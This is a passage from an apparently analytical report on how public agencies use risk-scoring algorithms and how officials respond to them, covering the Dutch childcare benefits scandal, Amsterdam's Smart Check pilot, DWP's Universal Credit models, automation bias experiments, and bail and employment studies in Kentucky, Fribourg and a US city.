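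The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of nurseries and childminders. From 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority scored applications for the risk that they were wrong, using a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that, from March 2016 to October 2018, the model's indicators had included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. It judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

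Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff who received a high-scoring application learned that it was risky but not why. Their position resembled the British caseworker's, except that the Dutch officials knew the model had flagged the case, and so had a reason for suspicion that they could not test. Parents were worse off, because they had to answer a suspicion that nobody could explain to them.

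The consequences for parents depended more on the law than on the model. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee of inquiry's report from December 2020, described an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, or who had made a small paperwork mistake, could have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the administrative courts, which had upheld this reading of the law for years. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified.

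A biased algorithm caused only part of the harm in this scandal, which people often cite as an example of what such algorithms can do. Many of the families came to officials' attention without any model, when a fraud team suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to all its clients. The scoring model did increase the number of foreign parents under scrutiny, and the repayment rule then made that scrutiny financially ruinous. With a milder rule, the same model would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer people would have gone bankrupt.

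### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model to select social assistance applications for closer review. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained the city's documents and published an account in 2025. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups of applicants equally.

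The designers took more care than most, choosing a type of model that people can inspect and leaving nationality, gender and age out of the 15 applicant characteristics it used. They trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations by the city's own staff. In testing, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The designers then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more than others, until the gap had largely gone.

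In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city abandoned it that November.

The exact size of the new bias is uncertain because the pilot was small and wrongly flagged few people in each nationality and gender group. The model's failure to find more errors is stronger evidence of a problem. The city had corrected the model using old investigations, but neither its accuracy nor its fairness carried over to new applicants. Amsterdam limited the harm to a pilot because it had set targets for the model beforehand and was willing to stop when the model missed them.

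### The Universal Credit review model

DWP is now testing a model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which checks existing Universal Credit claims. An agent looks through the claim, asks the claimant for evidence, interviews them and tells them the result. Until now, the department has selected most of the claims using rules based on data analysis and added some at random. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that researchers had warned that selection by the new model might disadvantage some claimants.

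The existing rules leave room for improvement. By March 2025 agents had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found something wrong, including underpayments, in 21 per cent of them, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). They found nothing wrong in about 906,000. The share of incorrect claims fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the third, as the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 a year to more than 900,000. The claims may have become more accurate, or the selection may have got worse as the programme grew.

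Stevens reports in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, an article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that the National Audit Office noted that the early figure of 32 per cent was similar to the share of errors in the department's random samples. If so, the targeting was adding very little at that stage, although the department had started with cases it considered lower-risk.

So the department has a reasonable case for trying a model. With better selection, the same number of agents would find more errors and review fewer correct claims. By the department's figures, the reviews had saved £1.17 billion by March 2025, against spending of £358 million. About half of that saving is a forecast of overpayments that would have continued into later years. DWP also says that the reviews are not fraud investigations.

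That distinction matters when reading what ministers tell Parliament. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no breakdown. The answer is consistent with using a model to select claims for a review, which can still require claimants to produce months of bank statements.

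The advances model is the best evidence of how the new one might perform. The department found it about three times as good at identifying fraud risk as a random control group, with a median delay to payment of one day. But the sums are small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. It added that wider improvements to its controls had prevented much more fraud. The department cannot say what the model cost, because it does not separate this from its other spending on data analysis.

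The results on fairness are mixed. The department compared how often the model flagged requests from each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud. Claimants aged 45 and over, and people who were not UK nationals, faced more referrals than the confirmed fraud justified. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) nevertheless reports "minimal concerns" about discrimination and says that the department will retrain the model. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, the department could test only age. Too few claimants had answered its optional questions about the others, so nobody knows whether the model is fair with respect to disability or ethnicity.

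Critics have mostly asked for openness. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, members of the Public Accounts Committee warned that a model trained on historical data could take on human biases, and they asked to see the fairness results from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department had kept its 2024 analysis private for fear of helping fraudsters, then briefed the committee in private and published a new assessment in July 2025. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, has since argued that such tools will fail without public trust. The fear of helping fraudsters is a reasonable ground for withholding the model's exact inputs and weights, but a much weaker one for withholding error rates by age or nationality, which would be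 of little use to them.

The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, is more favourable to the department. It praises the department for testing new ideas on a small scale before expanding them, but says the department should apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns. This judgement concerns the department's general method and does not guarantee that a particular model works.

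Other critics are concerned with the reviews themselves, regardless of how the department selects people for them. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and raised serious doubts about whether the process can stay fair as it expands to millions of people. Their interviews can show what kinds of bad experiences people have, but are too few to show how common these are.

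Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whom the department reviewed repeatedly over two years, although her doctor had warned that she was a suicide risk. There is no sign that a model selected her. But the department already knew about the risk, the most important fact in her case, and still started the next review. A model that predicts only errors would not take account of that risk either.

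Her case also shows how little one may learn about a claimant from the result of a review. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, after agents looked at her income from a lodger and the service charges on her flat. The Independent Case Examiner, a complaints body, later found that the department had given her wrong advice about the service charges. If the department's data recorded only that a review had found an overpayment, a model would treat her case the same as one in which the claimant had made the mistake.

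To judge the new model, the department would have to compare it with what it would otherwise do, which Liu and colleagues, following earlier research, call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Beating random selection is not enough if the existing rules also do. The department already reviews some claims at random and others under its rules, so it could publish the error rate for each method next to the model's. It could also publish how many of the people each method selected had made correct claims.

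## How a score or recommendation changes what the official does

Many agencies show officials a score or a recommendation and hope that it will improve their decisions, though the Department for Work and Pensions hides its risk scores from the caseworkers who decide on Universal Credit advances. Seeing a score or recommendation can affect what officials do in three ways. It may change what they believe about the case. It may bring out a bias, so that they trust the machine too much, or only when it suits them. Or it may change who takes the blame if the decision turns out badly. Designers mostly have the first in mind, but field studies in Kentucky and Switzerland found effects that a change in belief cannot easily explain.

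### Belief

Suppose a caseworker thinks a jobseeker will need 100 days to find work, and a model predicts 200. A sensible caseworker will move part of the way towards the prediction. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, write the new expectation as λb + (1 − λ)p, where b is the caseworker's own estimate, p is the prediction, and λ is the weight the caseworker gives to b. If λ is 0.7, the new expectation is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200, or 130 days. The weight should be high if the caseworker's estimates are usually more precise than the model's, and low if they are not. But caseworkers rarely know how precise a model is, so they may choose the weight badly. A caseworker who sets it at 1 ignores the model altogether, which is an extreme form of what researchers call algorithm aversion.

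Bail decisions in Kentucky show that a prediction can affect what a judge decides. Within a day of an arrest, a court employee telephones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision in a few minutes. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 to score defendants' risk of rearrest or of missing court. A defendant got seven points for having another case pending, and two each for a previous misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13. Scores of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Judges heard only the level, so one more point, for an old felony conviction, would have changed what the judge heard from "moderate" to "high".

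Albright compared defendants just on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. From June 2011, judges received the same recommendation for both groups, yet they were 9.9 percentage points more likely to release those on the low side without money bail. A judge who hears "low" probably does think the defendant is safer. But the judge may also be more willing to release someone when they can cite that label if the release goes wrong, so even this result may not be entirely due to judges' beliefs about risk.

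### Automation bias

Automation bias includes following a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, and failing to look for such signs. The idea comes from studies of aviation and health care, where people have long relied on automated aids. A caseworker with this bias may refuse a valid claim because the software flagged it, or approve an invalid one because the software did not flag it.

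People may defer to a machine because they think it is more likely to be right than they are, or because checking it is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report adds that how far people defer seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether they have to answer for their decisions.

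Officials may agree with a machine because it is right, so a test for bias needs some evidence that contradicts the machine. It also needs a comparison with human advice, since people might defer to any expert who gives them a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, point out that earlier experiments on risk scores in criminal courts lacked both. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands to fill this gap, two with ordinary citizens and one with civil servants.

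Participants imagined sitting on a school board, as lay people in the Netherlands sometimes do. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random half of the participants that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and told the other half that consultants had produced it. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

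The written evaluations gave participants reason to doubt the score. One teacher scored only 4, but the personnel officer always criticized a different teacher. A participant who followed the score would dismiss a teacher whose evaluation was mixed or even glowing. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite her reputation as a good teacher.

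The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher who scored 4. The last two columns compare versions in which that teacher had a Dutch or a Moroccan surname, and include only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
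| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted consultants, and most overruled both. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. None of the experiments found automation bias, even though participants who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a fair reason to follow the score.

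In the experiments, however, participants could very easily see that the machine might be wrong, because the score and the evaluation were side by side in a small table. In a real office, the contradictory evidence may be on page 40 of a file, or somebody may find it only by telephoning the claimant. Participants also made just one decision, with a tool they had never used. Pilots, by contrast, learn over years that their instruments are nearly always right, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves expect that officials could become more deferential as they get used to systems that work well.

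### Selective adherence

The surnames were included to test for selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. Agencies often rely on officials to catch a biased algorithm's mistakes, but officials who share the algorithm's bias will let those mistakes through.

In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher was called El Amrani than when she had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively and that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm does not stop them from doing so.

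The evidence that people use algorithms to confirm their prejudices is thin. The difference between the surnames is statistically significant at the usual threshold on the one-sided test that the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference also came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9 per cent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 per cent the Dutch one. Among those who thought the score came from an algorithm, the gap was only one percentage point (11.6 and 10.6 per cent), though chance could explain why it was smaller than the gap for consultants.

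Civil servants did the reverse and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this was because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had taught officials to watch for discrimination. The government had resigned over the scandal only weeks before the survey, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had also made officials wary of algorithms, since civil servants who had not known that public bodies used them were about as likely to follow the algorithm as to follow the consultants.

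Nobody tested the civil servants before the scandal, which weakens this explanation. They may already have been less prejudiced than the citizens. Or they may have guessed what the experiment was about and given a respectable answer, especially as the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. Civil servants favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher by a similar margin when the advice came from consultants, so distrust of algorithms alone did not cause the reversal. The experiment cannot show whether the reversal lasted or whether officials would behave the same way when handling a real case unobserved.

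Evidence from real decisions is more worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study by Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. Judges may have had other information that explained some of the difference. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, however, lay people also followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one.

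An official can also follow advice selectively without being prejudiced. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether street-level officials defer to AI recommendations or ignore those that contradict their professional knowledge. They found that officials trust recommendations that confirm their own judgement. This is reasonable if their judgement is good. An experienced child-protection screener who distrusts a surprisingly low score may know something that the model doesn't account for. But this selectivity makes the model less useful, because officials are least inclined to follow its advice when they are wrong, which is when it would help most.

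### Experiments with professionals

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to care about getting the answer right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more the faster they finish, for tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, which included all four that found no bias.

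Officials' own accounts are consistent with this. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Some ignored it, but few simply deferred to it. But interviews probably understate deference, since few professionals would say they simply follow the tool, and some may not notice that they do.

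*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people who can overrule a discriminatory AI will do so. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed addition test or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked those who had done well.

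One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and, as a result, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. They did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them.

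Yet the generic AI changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. So an official can often overrule a machine, feel independent of it, and still make decisions that shift towards its recommendations. An agency that counts overrides to check whether its staff think for themselves would miss this influence.

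Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But the professionals may have been making the choices they would have made anyway, rather than selectively adhering to the AI's advice. Their preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices just as much when they had no AI. Someone who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, whether or not they pay attention to it.

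EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, and that organisations should monitor the results of decisions and tell staff when to override a machine's advice. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it did not test any such guidance, although participants asked for it in follow-up interviews. They also said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that how an official uses a machine's advice depends partly on what the organisation will reward or punish.

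Most of these experiments measure only one of two kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the American public, found that the public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials. It did not measure how often people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. This second kind of error may well be more common in an agency that uses a model to select cases for review, and it is much harder to notice.

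### A recommendation as cover

If a judge releases a defendant who then misses court or commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge instead sets money bail that the defendant cannot pay, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have behaved. Judges who worry about their reputation therefore have a reason to be harsh, even with defendants who are probably safe to release.

A recommendation can change this calculation without telling the judge anything new. Albright models a judge who compares how much each choice is likely to damage their own reputation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and that the judge would lose 10 points of reputation for it. The expected loss from release is 2 points. Money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, for which the judge would lose 3 points, so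 the expected loss is 1.5 points and the judge sets bail. Now suppose the law recommends release, so that the judge can share the blame and would lose only 5 points for misconduct. The expected loss from release falls to 1 point, and the judge releases the defendant, although the chance of misconduct is still 20 per cent.

A Kentucky law made it possible to test whether recommendations influence judges by informing them or by reducing the blame they face. Judges already had defendants' risk levels when the law added a recommendation in June 2011, and the scoring method did not change. If recommendations matter only as information, the law should have had no effect, because judges learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations reduce blame, judges should have become more lenient towards low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones,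 for whom the law added no recommendation.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges needed only to give the court employee a reason as short as "flight risk" to depart from the recommendation.

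Some of that increase may have had other causes, because the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants with 13 and 14 points, who were much alike except that the recommendation applied only to those with 13. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more lenient towards defendants with 13 points. Part of this gap arose because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because defendants with 14 points were more likely to have felony convictions. But both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

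That figure still includes any judges who had not used the risk levels until the law required it. To estimate how common this was, Albright went back to the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. Dividing the first by the second suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

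The range looks more precise than it is, because it comes from less than three months of data before the law and treats the 80 per cent estimate as exact. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points, so any judge could tell they were low-risk without hearing the label. The share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

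The recommendation almost certainly had an effect of its own. Whether it worked by reducing blame is less certain, because court records do not show what judges were worried about. Albright cites New York judges who routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people, as one would expect of judges who wanted to avoid blame. But Kentucky's judges may also have taken the law as a sign of what the legislature thought right, or found it easier to accept a recommendation than to think of a reason against it. Albright is more cautious in the summary of the study on the Minneapolis Fed's website, speaking only of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

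Recommendations can make officials harsher as well as more lenient. Albright cites David Hausman's finding that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's release rate fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the change in recommendations.

### Judges before elections

If blame matters to judges, they should pay more attention to a recommendation when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with American bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

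Judges' beliefs about risk cannot easily explain this pattern, because a defendant does not become more dangerous in the weeks before a vote. But a judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice gives an election opponent material for a campaign advertisement. It is also possible that judges become tougher before elections and would have detained more of these people even without an algorithm. Either way, Angelova and colleagues found that the extra caution came with hardly any change in the rate of misconduct before trial, and they concluded that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

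### A prediction as a yardstick

In Kentucky the law set out what judges should do, whereas the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave its caseworkers only a prediction, which had a very different effect. The service wanted to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early, so that caseworkers could give them more help. Arni and Körtner report on an experiment with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

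At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and estimated how long the person would be out of work. An algorithm used the answers and administrative records to predict the length of unemployment. For a random half of their jobseekers, each caseworker then saw this prediction on a "barometer" with colour bands divided at 90 and 180 days. Because every caseworker had jobseekers in both halves, differences between caseworkers could not distort the comparison.

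The predictions led caseworkers to do the opposite of what the service wanted. They became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people the algorithm predicted would find work within 90 days, but did not do more for those it predicted would struggle. The extra attention seems to have worked, since the people predicted to find work quickly lowered the pay they were willing to accept and found jobs sooner. They did not earn less over the next two years and were no more likely to become unemployed again.

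Caseworkers favoured jobseekers with good prospects only when they could see the barometer's predictions. Among jobseekers whose predictions they did not see, they held no more early meetings with those they expected to find work quickly than with others. An obvious explanation for the favouring is what economists call cream-skimming, in which staff who are rewarded for placing people in jobs concentrate on those who are easiest to place. But caseworkers could have done this without an algorithm, by relying on their own estimates.

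Arni and Körtner's explanation is that supervisors could measure caseworkers against the prediction. Swiss employment offices track how quickly jobseekers find work, and supervisors discuss the results with their staff. Normally a caseworker can say that a jobseeker who is still unemployed after six months was a difficult case, but that is harder if the algorithm predicted the jobseeker would find work in 80 days.

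In their model, a supervisor expects each case to end within some multiple of the predicted time. If the multiple is 1.2, a prediction of 80 days sets a limit of 96. A caseworker who expects the jobseeker to need 100 days has to shorten the case by only 4 per cent to avoid blame, and an extra meeting might be enough. A caseworker who expects 200 days would have to shorten it by more than half, so an extra meeting would probably be wasted. If the prediction is 240 days, the limit is 288, and either caseworker can expect to meet it without doing anything more. The model therefore implies that caseworkers will make the most effort when they expect a quick return to work and the algorithm also predicts one. In the experiment, meetings increased most in exactly these cases.

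The result is more striking because the predictions were very poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 per cent. Caseworkers do not seem to have simply believed the predictions. About three months later, they gave new estimates for 1,174 of the jobseekers. Seeing the predictions had only a modest effect on these estimates, although by then caseworkers had also had time to learn about the jobseekers in other ways. If they mostly kept to their own view of the case, they must have had another motive for holding the extra meetings.

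The study does not prove that this motive was fear of blame. The experiment did not measure whether supervisors looked at the predictions, as the model assumes. The algorithm also affected only one of the four things caseworkers could do, with no clear difference to sanctions, places on training and employment programmes, or the number of applications they required. That one effect is more likely to be due to chance than if all four had changed. Caseworkers may also have read a short prediction as a hint that a little encouragement would be enough. Still, the comparison with the other half of their jobseekers is good evidence against a simple preference for easy cases.

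### Shield or yardstick

Blame seems to have had opposite effects in Kentucky and Fribourg because the Kentucky system recommended an action and the Fribourg system predicted a result. A judge who followed the recommendation had done what the legislature asked, whatever the defendant did next, so judges could protect themselves by following it. Caseworkers got no such protection from accepting a prediction that a jobseeker would find work in 80 days. If the jobseeker took longer, the prediction made the caseworker look worse, so caseworkers had to treat it as a deadline to beat.

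A high risk score can act as a recommendation to be cautious, even if the agency insists that it is only information. For example, a child-protection screener might see a high score with no recommendation attached. If she investigates and finds nothing, she can cite the score to justify the intrusion, but if she closes the case and the child comes to harm, the score is evidence that she ignored a warning. Albright quotes a school therapist who worried about letting someone go after a tool had labelled them high-risk.

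An agency can influence how officials respond to a score or recommendation by choosing who sees it. Albright's account depends on judges being able to point to the recommendation afterwards, and Arni and Körtner's depends on supervisors being able to see the prediction. An employment service could test the second account fairly easily by showing predictions to all its caseworkers but hiding them from supervisors in a random half of cases. If Arni and Körtner are right, the extra meetings for people with good prospects should largely disappear in that half, provided that caseworkers know which cases their supervisors can see.

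## Officials' overrides compared with the algorithm alone

Caseworkers in Fribourg had good reason to stick to their own view of a jobseeker, because their estimates were better than the algorithm's. But officials also override algorithms that predict fairly well. An override can improve a decision if it draws on private information, meaning facts about the case that are available to the official but not to the system. It can make the decision worse if the official reads too much into those facts, or acts out of prejudice or fear of blame.

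Researchers find out which happens more often by comparing officials' decisions with the likely results of following the algorithm every time. Judging whether an agency was right to introduce the algorithm requires a different comparison, between officials who have it and officials who do not. *Better Together?* (2025) made this comparison in a field experiment in child protection.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

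Suppose a bail judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. Sixteen of the 80 then miss court or get arrested again, so the misconduct rate among the people she released is 20 per cent. If the court had followed an algorithm and released the same number, it would have chosen the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of those 80, and 10 of those 70 missed court or were arrested again. She detained the other 10, so nobody knows whether they would have done the same.

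If all ten would have behaved, following the algorithm would have led to misconduct by 10 people out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, which is much lower than the judge's rate. If none of them would have behaved, the figure would be 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent, which is higher than the judge's rate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels" a model learns from) exist only for the people officials selected. Assuming that the ten would have behaved like the 70 does not solve the problem, since the judge may have detained them for a good reason missing from the data.

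In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided the problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic US city where about 60 bail judges work in rotation. Defendants are assigned to whichever judge is on duty, so the assignment is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar mixes of defendants.

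Some judges are far more lenient than others, and the lenient judges' cases help to fill in the missing outcomes. The cases of a judge who released every low-scoring defendant would show the misconduct rate when all such defendants go free. Where no judge does this, Angelova and colleagues draw a line through the results of all the judges and extend it. Suppose that, among the low-scoring defendants in the example, the misconduct rate is 13 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent of them and 14 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 15 per cent. At that rate, following the algorithm would have led to misconduct by 12 of the 80, including two of the ten people whom the judge detained.

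The effect of the judge's overrides is the difference between two misconduct rates:

Δ(r) = J(r) − A(r)

Here r is the share of defendants the judge releases, J(r) is the misconduct rate among those released, and A(r) is what that rate would be if the judge followed the algorithm and released the same share. In the example, r is 80 per cent and Δ is 20 − 15, or 5 percentage points. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate.

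The judge's decisions and the algorithm's have to be compared at the same release rate, because a judge can override an algorithm without disagreeing about who is dangerous. A strict judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants but release fewer of them. Her Δ is zero because she differs from the algorithm only in how much risk she accepts. Δ can be above or below zero only if the judge ranks defendants differently.

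### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with a recommendation, two risk scores from 1 to 6, and the facts behind the scores. They overrode 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the city could have released as many people with about 300 fewer offences a year.

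Nearly 70 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release by lottery. This estimate is much less certain than the others, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. But a simpler comparison also suggests that the judges were poor at picking out risky defendants. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the people they released, and an estimated 14.7 per cent if they had released everybody. Judges who were good at detaining the riskiest people would have made the first figure lower than the second. (Releasing everybody would still have meant slightly more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because the judges released only 83 per cent.)

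These results depend on extending the line beyond what most judges did. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one makes the best or worst assumption about every detained defendant. The line does not have to extend far, because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

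The algorithm that outperformed the judges was a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of the judges would have done worse than a machine learning model that used the same facts.

### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges would do well, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones. Luck does not explain the differences, because a judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

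To see whether private information was responsible, Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that predicted which defendants the judges would release, using only facts that the algorithm also had. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same results, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions beat their model's predictions, which suggests that they had useful information beyond those facts. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by consistently weighing the recorded facts in their usual way and ignoring everything else.

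The report contained some of the private information, but the algorithm did not use it. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict their risk. They were also more willing than the better judges to release defendants when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

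Events in other cases also influenced the judges. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, this extra caution mostly affected low-risk defendants and did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate.

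Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about what mattered to them when setting money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford, and less to demographics, especially race. In court they set money bail less often and ordered supervision or addiction treatment more often. These judges may therefore have done more than predict well. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, they also used what they knew to choose the right help, which an algorithm that only ranks people by risk cannot do.

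Even with hundreds of cases each, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones, so that they could override the algorithm while the rest had to follow it. The "better" group in these comparisons is rough because it includes every judge except those whom the data showed to be at least 90 per cent likely to do worse than the algorithm.

### Risk and benefit in Swedish employment offices

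Detaining the defendant most likely to commit misconduct prevents the most misconduct, but the jobseeker most at risk of long-term unemployment may not be the one who would benefit most from help. Suppose an employment service has one place left on a course that would raise Anna's chance of finding work within six months from 10 to 12 per cent, and Björn's from 50 to 65 per cent. Björn would benefit far more from the course, although Anna is at greater risk of long-term unemployment.

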